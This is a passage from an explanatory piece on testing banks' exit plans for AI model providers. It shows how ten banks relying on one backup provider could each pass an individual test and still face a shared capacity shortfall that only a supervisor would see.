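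The most practical objection is that exit plans may not work. There seem to be no published figures on how many banks have tested theirs for AI. A seemingly thorough plan to leave a provider over six months can be useless if the provider fails suddenly, and a bank has little incentive to test its plan by interrupting a service that works. It could test in small steps instead. For example, a bank with 26 processes on one model could move a different process to its backup for a day each month and test them all in just over two years.

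Tests at single banks can still miss a collective problem. Suppose ten banks name the same backup provider, which has 20% of its capacity to spare, and each bank would need 5%. Every bank would pass its own test, but only four could switch if all ten needed to on the same day. A supervisor that collects all ten plans can see this shortfall, which no bank can see from its own plan. It could then make some of the banks choose a different backup, or a model they run themselves, before the capacity is needed.
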